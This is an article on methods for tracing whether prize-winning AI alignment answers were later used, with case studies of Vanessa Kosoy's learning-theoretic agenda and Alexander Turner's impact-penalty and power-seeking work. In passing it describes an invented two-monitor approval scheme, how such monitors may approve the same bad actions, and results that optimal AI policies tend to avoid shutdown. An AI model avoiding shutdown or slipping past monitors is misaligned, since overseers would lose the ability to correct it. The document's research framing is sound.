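# Tracing whether prize-winning alignment answers were later built upon

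## What counts as building on a prize-winning answer, and how it is traced

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Since 2017, funders have run several contests that pay for answers to open questions about it. On the Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on the subject, a "bounty" is a payment for a one-off task, often called a "prize" when judges pick the winner of a competition. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. It drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and made 17 awards, according to its page on LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the Alignment Forum. (The page lists a total of $50,000 paid, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.) A larger contest in 2022 was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, including things its human overseers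 cannot check. Its organizers received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners.

Judges in these contests have little to go on except the submitted text. An idea's value becomes clearer over the following years, as people use it or don't. A funder deciding whether to run another contest or spend the same money on grants or salaries would want to know how useful past winning ideas proved. Contests also take organizers' time. As entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell, observers named two bottlenecks, which were the prize's lack of prestige and the amount of time it took to run.

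### A scale of uptake

Later writing can treat a winning answer in very different ways, which a raw count of references doesn't distinguish. The scale below has five grades. Its invented examples all concern one imaginary winning entry, the "two-key rule", under which an AI system may take an irreversible action only if two separately trained monitors approve.

| Grade | What the later work does | Invented example |
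|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | Names the answer and moves on | A survey lists the two-key rule among a dozen ideas for limiting AI agents. |
| 2. Discussion | Weighs the answer but builds nothing from it | A forum post spends four paragraphs on whether two monitors would share blind spots. |
| 3. Use | Applies the answer as it stands | A team runs its coding agent under the two-key rule while studying something else. |
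| 4. Extension or refutation | Develops, tests or disproves the answer | An experiment finds that monitors with the same training data approve the same bad actions. |
| 5. Adoption into an agenda | Commits a researcher or group to a line of work that starts from the answer | A lab's published two-year plan includes training monitors whose mistakes do not overlap, so that the two-key rule can work. |

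Uptake in the strict sense, which starts at grade 3, means that later work uses, extends, tests or refutes an answer. A mention or a few paragraphs of discussion do not count.

That cut-off has precedents in research on citations. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, sorted citations in computational linguistics into four types: related work, comparison, using the cited work and extending it. They counted only using and extending as important. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), a study of language models as research tools, similarly divides citations into context, use and extension, and counts only the last two as "adoption". When a paper cites the same thing several times, the strongest sentence decides the grade, so a paper that extends the two-key rule in one sentence of its methods section would count as extending it even if ten sentences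 in its introduction only name the rule.

Whether a refutation counts as building on an answer is contentious. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, hold that criticism should generally not count towards an article's impact. This makes sense if the impact measure will be used to reward the author, but a contest on an open problem has a different purpose. If a winning answer provokes a proof that a whole class of designs cannot work, researchers can stop trying those designs, which is a useful result for the funder. A one-line dismissal still counts only as a mention.

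The wording of a citation can also mislead. Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) point out in *Crystal* that a citation may look like pure background but introduce a concept on which the whole citing paper depends. A reasonable test is to ask what in the later work would have to change if the answer were removed. If only the reference list would change, the grade is 1, however warmly the citation is worded.

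Each hit needs a second label for who did the work. It is self-uptake if the work was done by the winner or the winner's co-authors, and independent uptake if it was done by people who have not written with the winner. Self-uptake still counts, and spending years on an idea is fairly strong evidence of confidence in it, but the winner already had the idea and might have pursued it without any contest. Independent uptake is better evidence that an answer was useful to the field.

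Co-authorship is a convenient boundary because anyone can check it, and there is some reason to think it reflects a real difference. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, measured distances in a network of 2.1 million researchers and found that people often cite those socially close to them, especially when they cite in support. A winner's office-mate or former mentor counts as independent if the two never published together, so such ties are worth noting. If a stranger builds on the idea first and later publishes with the winner, the stranger's first paper is independent uptake and the joint papers are self-uptake, so the check has to use the date of each work.

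### Citations

Citation tracing starts from an index such as Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, which are free search engines for research that list the later papers citing each paper. The person doing the tracing finds the winning answer's record, opens the list, goes to the passage in each paper that cites the answer, and grades the citation.

Most of the hits will probably be mentions. Valenzuela and colleagues labelled 465 citations by hand and judged 14.6% of them important. Two experts who both labelled a subset agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a citation was important or incidental, and 83.6% of the time on the four finer types.

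Semantic Scholar's flag for "influential" citations is a shortcut. It comes from a classifier developed by Valenzuela and colleagues, which uses features such as how often a paper cites the work, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we follow" appear nearby. In their own test, the classifier could find 90% of the important citations, and 65% of those it picked out were important. Collison and colleagues compared Semantic Scholar's flags with human labels on 1,783 citation passages from psychology, medicine and computer science. Only 58% of the flagged citations were influential by the human labels, and only 53% of the influential ones were flagged.

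Crystal, the method that Collison and colleagues propose instead, has a language model rank all the references in a paper against each other three times, in shuffled order, and takes a majority vote. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the judge, 72% of its picks were right and it found 64% of the influential citations. That is a clear improvement and would matter in a study of thousands of papers, but for a prize entry with fifteen citations it makes more sense to read all fifteen. A hurried human reader could easily make the same mistakes as Crystal, which underrates citations in short passages and citations that share a sentence with several others, and overrates work that the citing authors describe at length.

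Semantic Scholar also has a programming interface, which is convenient for tracing many answers, but an empty result from it is weak evidence that nobody cited an answer. Collison and colleagues used it to collect papers citing work from the 1996 volume of a computational linguistics venue. The interface returned reference data for 4,216 of the 29,308 citing papers, largely because publishers' licences restrict what it may share. Scraping the website raised the figure to 18,451.

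Recent papers need extra care because language models now help to write many of them. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers and prompted six models to fill each gap with a new sentence and real references. In the human originals, 19% of citations contrasted the cited work with the authors' own or disagreed with it, compared with 11% to 17% in the models' versions. Where a human had written a contrasting citation, the model's version kept that stance at most about half the time. The models also chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human choices. Many of their references matched no record in a large database, partly because the models had garbled or invented them.

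This experiment tested gap-filling with models that are now old, and it did not measure what ends up in print. Still, the bias it found would make prize entries harder to trace, because a machine-drafted survey would tend to pass over an obscure entry in favour of something famous. Even where the entry does appear, praise for it may not mean that anyone read it. A grade of 3 or above should therefore rest on the later paper's methods or results, never on praise in its introduction.

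Some authors use an idea without citing its source. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) searched the full text of physics papers for catchphrases that refer to a particular discovery, such as "quantum discord". They counted a hidden citation whenever a paper used the phrase but cited none of the papers that founded the topic. On average, a founding paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, an estimate they call provisional. The founding papers were famous, averaging 434 explicit citations each, so this ratio is a poor guide for a contest entry that few people have read.

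Two of their other results affect how to search for later work. For 78.8% of the 880 founding papers, the catchphrase appeared in neither the title nor the abstract, and other people had typically coined it. A search on the winner's own vocabulary can therefore miss most mentions of the idea, so the search also needs to include the terms other people use for it. For most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a review or later application, which in turn cited the founding paper. It is therefore also worth checking which papers cite the works that cite the winner.

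Searching by idea can turn up work by people who reached the same idea independently (convergence). A match in content with no name, link or citation is a lead to follow up, and it should not receive a grade until something connects it to the winner.

### Links between forum posts

Much alignment theory never becomes a paper. It appears as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which citation indexes cover badly, and writers there credit one another with hyperlinks. Forum-link tracing means following those links. The site software automatically lists "pingbacks", the later posts that link to a post, at the foot of that post. Much as with citations, the tracer opens the winning post, visits every pingback, finds the sentence that contains the link and grades it. The pingbacks of any post that reaches grade 3 also need checking, because third parties often link to the follow-up they happened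 to read rather than to the winning post.

The pingback lists have gaps. When LessWrong introduced pingbacks, it displayed only the five linking posts with the highest karma (the site's voting score), while GreaterWrong, an alternative way of browsing the same posts, displayed them all. Checking both sites takes a minute. Some older forms of link did not register. Other gaps are harder to fill because pingbacks register only links between posts. They miss ideas taken up in private documents or chat channels, and posts that mention the winner by name without a link.

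Where contest organizers publish the entries can make tracing harder. The organizers of the 2023 AI Alignment Awards put the full winning submissions on the contest's own website and published a single announcement on LessWrong with seven abstracts and the judges' comments. A link to that announcement could refer to any of the seven winners or to the contest in general.

Finding unlinked mentions would require the whole literature as searchable text. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an early attempt to treat alignment research as a corpus, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues used an algorithm to group the documents without human labels. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), they found five clusters, including foundational theory, the alignment of agents that act in an environment, and work on extracting human preferences. Such clusters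 can suggest where to look for work that built on an answer, but they cannot establish who took what from whom. The clustering also dates from June 2022, too early to cover what followed most contests.

More recently, Matt Brooks collected every post and comment from 2024 and 2025 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, and offered to share the code and data. The corpus is not specific to alignment, and Brooks was exploring general uses of such analysis. But a similar collection of LessWrong posts would let someone search for a winner's answer in words the winner never used, which isn't possible with pingbacks or a title search.

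### The LessWrong Review

A link shows only that a later author thought of the post. LessWrong also holds an annual vote, called the Review, on whether the community still values posts after the excitement has passed. The team that runs LessWrong likens the Review to peer review for the site. It takes place each winter and covers posts that are one to two years old, so the Review of 2024 posts began in December 2025.

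In the first of three phases, users cast preliminary votes for two weeks, and a post needs two to advance. Four weeks of discussion follow, during which a post must receive at least one written review. The last two weeks are for a quadratic vote, in which each additional vote for the same post uses more of the voter's allotment than the one before. In *Voting results for the 2024 Review* (February 2026), LessWrong team member RobertM reported that of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, 671 were nominated and 196 got at least one review and a positive total. The top 50, about 1% of the year's posts, earned a place in the site's "Best of" collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted.

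A high place means that several hundred regular users still thought well of a post, though established users count for more because the organizers weight each ballot by the user's voting power on the site. A post can rank high because it is a pleasure to read, even if no one has used it. The written reviews are better evidence, since a reviewer who describes how the post changed a piece of later work gives a named lead to follow.

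The Review can also pick up a winner's own continuing work. In *Voting results for the 2023 Review*, "The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023" by Vanessa Kosoy, who had won money in the AI Alignment Prize, placed 46th. The report is about Kosoy's own programme, so the ranking is evidence that Kosoy kept building on that work and that readers approved of it. For many winners, absence from the Review means almost nothing, because an entry that existed only as a PDF on a contest website was never eligible.

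### Agenda catalogues

An answer reaches the top of the scale when it shapes a research agenda, a public statement of the problems and methods that a researcher or group plans to pursue. Agendas are scattered over papers, posts and organizations' websites, so a catalogue makes them easier to find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is a recent and very broad one, a project of the consultancy Arb Research and the third in an annual series. Its compilers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint server, all the Alignment Forum posts and a year's worth of Twitter. They kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links and sorted them by agenda.

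A typical entry on the review's website covers weak-to-strong generalization, the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones. It gives a one-sentence summary, an explanation of how the work is supposed to help, some researchers' names, a guess at the number of full-time staff (between 2 and 20) and a list of outputs. A reader can trace a winning answer by finding the closest entry, looking there for the winner and people who have cited the winner, and then checking what the outputs cite. Earlier editions of the review show whether the agenda is new. The review also has a "graveyard" for agendas that the compilers know to be inactive, which helps date when work on an agenda ended.

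Continued work on a question does not show that anyone built on a particular answer to it. The 2022 contest asked for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, and the 2025 catalogue has an entry on extracting latent knowledge, with nine outputs. People are therefore still working on the problem, but only the outputs themselves can show whether any of them drew on any of the 32 winning proposals.

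The compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the areas. They write that although they try to include early and hard-to-read work, "in general we fail", so they would be likely to miss a contest entry with a small following. The catalogue also contains errors. A commenter speaking for AE Studio, a company whose work had its own entry, reported that the three listed outputs had correct links but apparently invented titles, and that the critique listed beside them did not seem to exist. It is safer to use a catalogue to find agendas and to grade only from each agenda's own text.

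### Careers

The last method is career tracing, which looks at what prize winners did after the award. Even if a prize does little for an idea, it may help the author, who might use the money or recognition to move into alignment work full time. Career tracing involves collecting CVs, staff pages, author lists and forum profiles, dating each position, and comparing those dates with the date of the award.

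In a close precedent, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants worth $803,650 from a fund that supports AI safety among other causes. Each grant was at least two years old. Sempere deliberately kept the method quick, searching briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Sempere judged that 11 grants had done as well as expected or better and 6 had fallen short, but found too little information to judge the other 6, which accounted for 36% of the money.

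Sempere was at first inclined to read that silence as failure, but following up on some of the grants showed that several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The same will be true of prize winners, some of whom write under a pseudonym or ask the organizers not to name them. A quick search that finds nothing should therefore be recorded as "unknown", and emailing the winner may be more useful than another hour of searching.

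Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare significantly better. This points to the main weakness of career tracing as evidence about prizes. Someone able to win an alignment contest may well have been heading for an alignment job already, and separating the prize's effect from that requires a comparison with similar people who did not win. A winner who goes on to a distinguished career in another part of the field also has not necessarily built on the winning answer, so each of the winner's later works has to pass the same test as a stranger's would.

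### A protocol for one answer

The methods miss different things, so judging an answer fairly requires several of them. Working in the following order avoids most of the mistakes above.

1. **Fix the text and the date.** Save the entry as the judges read it, with the date of the award and the address of the announcement. If the author revised the entry afterwards, keep the versions apart.

2. **List the earlier versions.** Look for drafts, posts, talks and preprints from before the contest. Uptake of an early version is still uptake of the idea, but nothing that appeared before the award can be an effect of winning it.

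3. **State the idea in one or two plain sentences.** Leave out the winner's coinages, then write down every name that other people use for it. For the invented two-key rule this might produce "dual approval", "monitor agreement" and "redundant oversight".

4. **Search by title.** Put the exact title into Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and LessWrong, and do the same for each earlier version. Go through the pingbacks of every version that exists as a post. Check the Review for the year in which the post appeared.

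5. **Search by author.** Use the winner's real name and any forum pseudonym. Collect the winner's later publications and draw up a list of co-authors with the year of each first joint work, since this list will separate self-uptake from independent uptake.

6. **Search by idea.** Run the phrases from step 3 through the same sites, and read the outputs under the nearest entry in an agenda catalogue. Set aside matches that have no visible connection to the winner as possible convergence.

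7. **Grade each hit.** Read the passage in full, apply the take-it-away test, and let the strongest passage decide. Note the date and whether the uptake is independent. When two grades seem equally good, give the lower one. For anything at grade 3 or above, look at who cites or links to that work in turn.

8. **Record the failed searches.** Write down the exact query, the site, the day and how many results were read. "Semantic Scholar, exact title, 12 November 2026, no record" is a finding that someone else can repeat next year. "No uptake" with no log behind it might rest on two days of work or on ten minutes with one search engine.

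## Two winners of the 2018 AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize paid for work that was already public. Anyone could enter a paper or blog post published during the round that offered a technical, philosophical or strategic idea about alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it. The first round drew so much good work that the three raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*).

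The fall from 40 entries in the first round to 10 in the last was steeper than it looks, because the last round stayed open for five and a half months and the first for only two. In entries per month, the rate went from about 21 to fewer than 2. (Part of the drop comes from a change of rules, since the fourth round allowed each person only one entry.)

Two of the winners, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, left long public records of their work. Kosoy won $11,500 over three rounds and Turner won $10,000 over two, together more than a third of all the money awarded.

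### Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy won the $7,500 first prize in the third round for her essay "The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda". Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic, and most valued its explanation of why she had chosen her research problems. She had already won $2,000 in each of the two earlier rounds for more technical work, and was already affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on alignment theory.

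The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. With such a theory, a researcher might prove that a particular AI design is aligned, given clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy compares this to computer security in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her update of the essay. A proof that a protocol is secure does not help a user whose password is a birthday, but it does reduce the problem to checking the assumptions.

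She starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every world a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates on what it observes and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, and the theory around it has other gaps.

One of them is traps, or irreversible mistakes. Suppose that in one possible world button A brings permanent reward and button B permanent ruin, while in another the effects are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by pressing a button, and by then the knowledge is useless. In learning theory, a learner is usually guaranteed to eventually do about as well as if it had known the truth from the start, but no learner can meet that guarantee in both of these worlds.

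Another gap is nonrealizability, which means the true world is not among the hypotheses the learner can consider. This is hard to avoid when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and the simulated Bob is simulating Alice, the computation never ends.

Kosoy's best-known answer to nonrealizability is infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) introduced in 2020, two years after the prize. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may leave part of the world unspecified, and the agent picks the action with the best guaranteed result over everything the hypothesis allows. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure $4 and a bet that pays either $10 or nothing. A Bayesian agent that assigns even odds takes the bet because it pays $5 on average. An infra-Bayesian agent with no basis for any odds takes the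 $4 because the bet could pay nothing.

Kosoy wrote that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay, or would have written it much later. Her comment appears under *Announcement*, in which Mowshowitz and Slepnev published the fourth-round results and closed the contest. She explained that she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but the prize seemed a suitable occasion. She added that, in hindsight, writing the essay was the right decision regardless of the prize.

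Her statement is only about the essay. She had already been doing the research, and the judges' praise implies that earlier writing on the topic existed but was less readable. So the prize probably led her to explain a research programme that already existed.

The 2023 update describes new results and slightly different priorities, but Kosoy still sends readers to the 2018 essay for the agenda's philosophy and says she mostly stands behind that essay. She wrote the update partly because people kept confusing the agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which is only one part of it, and partly to recruit. She said the agenda had many problems ready for people to work on in parallel, in reply to some alignment researchers' belief that adding people to a programme doesn't speed it up much.

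One of the open problems on her 2023 list was the computational cost of learning in an infra-Bayesian version of the "bandit" problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees what happens. Three years later Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, solved a special case. In their setting a hypothesis only partly determines the outcome of each choice, and an adversary fills in the rest. They measure the learner's shortfall, called regret, over $T$ rounds:

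$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

Here $V^*$ is the best average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, and $r(x_t, y_t)$ is the reward the learner gets from choice $x_t$ and outcome $y_t$. Kosoy had shown in her master's thesis that regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of these problems. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of about 100 after 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But she did not show there that a computer could run the learner in reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that achieves essentially the same growth rate in polynomial time when the constraints and rewards are linear. They also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out a fast method for them.

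The paper cites the awarded essay itself, eight years later, for the view that better learners of this kind are crucial to alignment. The citation is modest by the take-it-away test, since the theorems would hold without it. But the paper as a whole does more than mention the essay, because it carries out a task from the agenda the essay set out.

Others work on the agenda with Kosoy. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, she described the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) as herself and Appel. The two had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, with money from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a donor lottery. She was asking for the salary of a third researcher and raised nothing. CORAL evidently found someone anyway, because the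 2026 paper lists Vinayak Pathak's affiliation as CORAL.

Appel is the first author of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), another paper in the programme. Kosoy wrote *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) alone. She is also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and according to her LessWrong profile, her PhD research and her work for CORAL are the same.

She has worked hard to bring in others. From 2022 she advertised for a mathematician and for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism, and ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit where she directs AI research, offered a prize for work on the agenda. She has also taught the agenda in MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and has put her lectures online. When her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* was nominated for LessWrong's annual Review, she commented that the nomination puzzled her but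 that she still used the list with her students.

The clearest independent follow-up came from SPAR, a different mentoring programme. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built by a team of fifteen that included the mentor, Paul Rapoport. The agent stores a finite set of ways to evaluate a plan and ranks plans by their least favourable evaluation.

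The infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in a test environment where it had no basis for assigning probabilities. It also did well on Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second box. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box, the policy that pays more when the predictor is reliable.

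These are toy problems in which nothing carries over from one decision to the next, and the paper is presented as a proof of concept. But it depends entirely on infra-Bayesianism, so this is a clear case of extension. It extends the 2020 theory and cites the 2023 update for that theory's place in the wider agenda. The prize-winning essay is at least one step further back in this line of work.

Other researchers have discussed the agenda without building on it. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an Alignment Forum writer praised her insight but had trouble understanding parts of her view, and attributed some of this to how she explained it, a weakness the essay was meant to reduce.

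The essay gets the top grade on the five-grade scale because it sets out an agenda that a small group has pursued for eight years. Most of that work is self-uptake. It has also depended on much more money than the prize provided. In a single year, CORAL spent more than fifty times the essay's award.

### Alexander Turner's work on side effects

Turner's entries were about how to keep AI systems from causing side effects, a problem that the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made well known. A robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Nobody can write down everything that matters, so researchers have looked for a general solution.

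In the third round, Turner won $2,500 for two posts. "Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting" proposed giving the agent a list of acceptable kinds of change and penalizing it for any others. Turning a vase into shards would not be on the list. An agent that treats every unlisted change as bad may also try to stop people from making such changes, a problem called "clinginess". The second post, "Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures", was Turner's attempt to fix this. Mowshowitz and Slepnev were especially pleased with the discussion the posts started.

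Turner later described how much time the two posts took. He developed whitelisting in his spare time while doing research on molecule design and finishing coursework. He had the core idea within his first hour of thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then spent perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week on it over a few months, and also thought about it on walks, in the shower and in dull classes. He included the work in his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and an extended version became his final project for a statistics course. He had expected clinginess to take a whole summer, but he solved it after about 5 hours on a flight from Amsterdam to Portland. He then spent 3 more hours formalizing the answer and 5 making it look nice.

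Turner shared first place in the fourth round, winning $7,500 for "Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation". Attainable utility preservation (AUP) drops the list of permitted changes. It gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which need not be anything people care about, and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could achieve them. An agent that smashes a vase can no longer do well at any goal that needs the vase, so a penalty based on even arbitrary goals can detect much of the damage.

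*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the method in its later, published form. In state $s$, the agent compares each action $a$ with a baseline action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. For each auxiliary goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action $a$ now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the differences:

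$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward $R$ minus a scaled version of the penalty:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

The scale is often the sum of the $Q_i(s,a_0)$, the agent's total ability under the baseline. The designer sets $\lambda$, which controls how cautious the agent is.

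Suppose the robot with the box has three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, reaching the window and cleaning the carpet. If it does nothing, it could score 8, 6 and 6 on them, so the scale is their sum, 20. These numbers are invented.

| Action | Task reward | Flowers | Window | Carpet | Penalty ÷ scale | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
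| Go round the vase | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 8.95 | 8.5 |
| Go through the vase | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 |

With λ at 1, the robot still smashes the vase because the benefit of the shortcut outweighs the penalty. Above about 2.2, it goes around the vase. Above 180, it does nothing because the penalty for even the careful route outweighs the reward. The designer therefore has to choose a value between about 2.2 and 180.

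The robot receives a small penalty for getting closer to the window, even though this makes it more capable. The penalty deliberately covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring money, access or influence that its task doesn't require.

This connects AUP to Turner's later and more famous work on power. If having power means being able to achieve many different goals, then AUP roughly penalizes changes in power. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and four co-authors studied how common power-seeking is. They proved that in certain environments, the best policy for most possible reward functions keeps options open. Most of those policies avoid being switched off because it removes nearly every option.

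The side-effect work also continued. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested AUP in a game with many moving parts and found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects. In all of this work, Turner was building on his own earlier ideas.

Turner then grew more doubtful about the assumptions behind this research. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli pointed out that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and looked for power-seeking tendencies that don't depend on optimality. In an essay that year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that training a system with rewards does not generally make reward its goal. If this is right, adding an impact penalty to the reward doesn't guarantee that the system will aim to limit its impact. Turner moved on to steering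 language models by directly altering their internal activity.

Other people have kept using and criticizing the earlier results. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has a subsection defining AUP, which suggests more than a passing mention, and credits a 2020 paper by Turner and co-authors. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training AI systems to care for a vulnerable party, comes closer to a passing mention, with one sentence contrasting AUP with its own method on the ground that AUP protects the agent's own options. The contrast is fair, because AUP protects a vase only if breaking it would change what the agent itself could do, and harming a person might not change that.

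The power-seeking theorems have drawn a fuller response. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises three objections to the 2021 paper. First, Turner and colleagues argue for claims about avoiding shutdown, not for the more alarming claim that AI systems will pursue their goals with catastrophic results. Second, feasible technical fixes could remove the threat they describe. Third, facts about most possible reward functions are weak evidence of how an agent with one particular reward function will behave, which is close to Turner's own later doubt. This attempted refutation counts as uptake, though of a paper written well after the prize. The 2026 shutdown papers that cite Turner belong with Elliott Thornley's 2023 entry on the shutdown problem.

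So recent work cites the conference papers and rarely mentions the prize-winning forum posts. Someone who searched only for the posts' titles would conclude that little had come of them. Kosoy never replaced her essay with a conference paper on the same material, which may be why people still cite it directly.

Turner's influence is also harder to trace because other people may have reached the same ideas independently. During the contest, a commenter pointed out that they had written about whitelists and about keeping future options open ten years earlier. If a later paper uses either idea without citing Turner, the idea may therefore have come from elsewhere.

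### How far to trust the winners' accounts

Like Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI credited the prize. He won the first round with "Goodhart Taxonomy", a post on the ways that optimizing a stand-in for a goal can go wrong. In the comments on the prize results from Mowshowitz and colleagues, he wrote that the post had been in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent written, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also thought finishing it had got him writing in public and led to his later posts. He won money in two later rounds.

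These statements are some evidence, because the winners know their own habits and nobody else could see what they would have done without the prize. But they wrote them in public, under announcements by the people who had just paid them. There was also some pressure to credit the prize. After the second round, a reader objected that the top prize had gone to a 67-page paper that was already in the works. Someone replied that if judges rewarded only work that the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had caused theirs.

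Kosoy explained that she dislikes publishing without theorems. Her two earlier winning entries were mathematical, which makes it believable that she needed a push. But in 2023 she wrote another long overview, although she could not win this prize for it. Her reasons, such as having to keep explaining the agenda in private conversations, would have applied sooner or later anyway. Of the two possibilities she gave, a delay therefore seems more likely than no essay at all, though the delay could have lasted several years.

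Turner, by contrast, did not say that the prize had caused anything. Whitelisting was also a course project and part of an application to an alignment research centre, and either would have been reason enough to do it. His figures cover only the third-round posts, so they don't show whether winning $2,500 encouraged him to develop AUP for the next round.

People who tried and gave up, or never tried, are mostly missing from this evidence. One commenter had thought about writing more for the prize but did no extra work. Someone suggested surveying all applicants, because one person's experience might not be representative. This was a good suggestion, and would have taken little effort with about a hundred entries.

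### The dispute after the fourth round

Commenters on the final results argued about whether the prize had worked. One thought it had failed because a prize should produce research that would not otherwise exist, and the winners had increasingly been people of some standing who would have done the work anyway. This commenter thought that, as a result, others felt entering wasn't worth the effort. Another had felt discouraged as early as the second round because the winning entries looked so polished.

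A member of the LessWrong team added that, as far as they could see, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to do so. Turner replied that this was not true of him. He had been working on molecules, and during the school year he had no research funding and taught to support himself.

The opposing view was that a year is too short to judge. Its main defender agreed that paying top researchers for what they would have done anyway is, taken alone, a waste of money, but argued that prizes are supposed to change what people plan to do. If a few researchers are far better than the rest, they will win at first, and promising outsiders may need more than a year to notice a steady reward and train themselves to compete for it. Funders would therefore have to promise prizes well in advance, so that someone could safely start on an idea that needs six months.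 The commenter admitted that this would require a lot of money and trust.

The AI Alignment Prize never tested this theory, because it lasted only fourteen months and announced just one further round at a time. The falling number of entries is some evidence against the theory, though another commenter expected the number to level off, since fewer entries mean better odds for each entrant. Turner, a student in another field who won a small award and then a large one, is not a clear example of the promising outsider the theory describes, because he was already applying to an alignment centre with the work that won the small award.

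The organizers had come to doubt that money was the main attraction. One of them wrote that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Turner's hours support this. If "a few months" means three, his two third-round posts took between 80 and 145 hours, so his $2,500 prize came to about $17 to $31 an hour. Averaged over that round's 12 participants, the prize money was about $830 each, or $6 to $10 an hour if each worked as long as he did.

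The organizer's preferred remedy was more prestige, which is hard to supply. After reading the accounts from Turner and others, the same organizer concluded that a competition for the best work was probably a poor use of money, and that beginners would gain more from small, steady payments for studying and mentoring. This organizer had suggested closing the contest, mainly because running a project that didn't grow wasn't fun. A commenter who favoured continuing asked why the organizers didn't try a few more rounds with changes, given how few data points they had.

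Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize and told readers to pester him if he hadn't done so within a month. The first reminder came twelve hours before the deadline, and others followed. Eventually somebody looked through everything Mowshowitz had published since January, couldn't find the post, and asked whether it had ever come out. Nobody answered, and the write-up seems never to have appeared.

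## The winning proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, 2022

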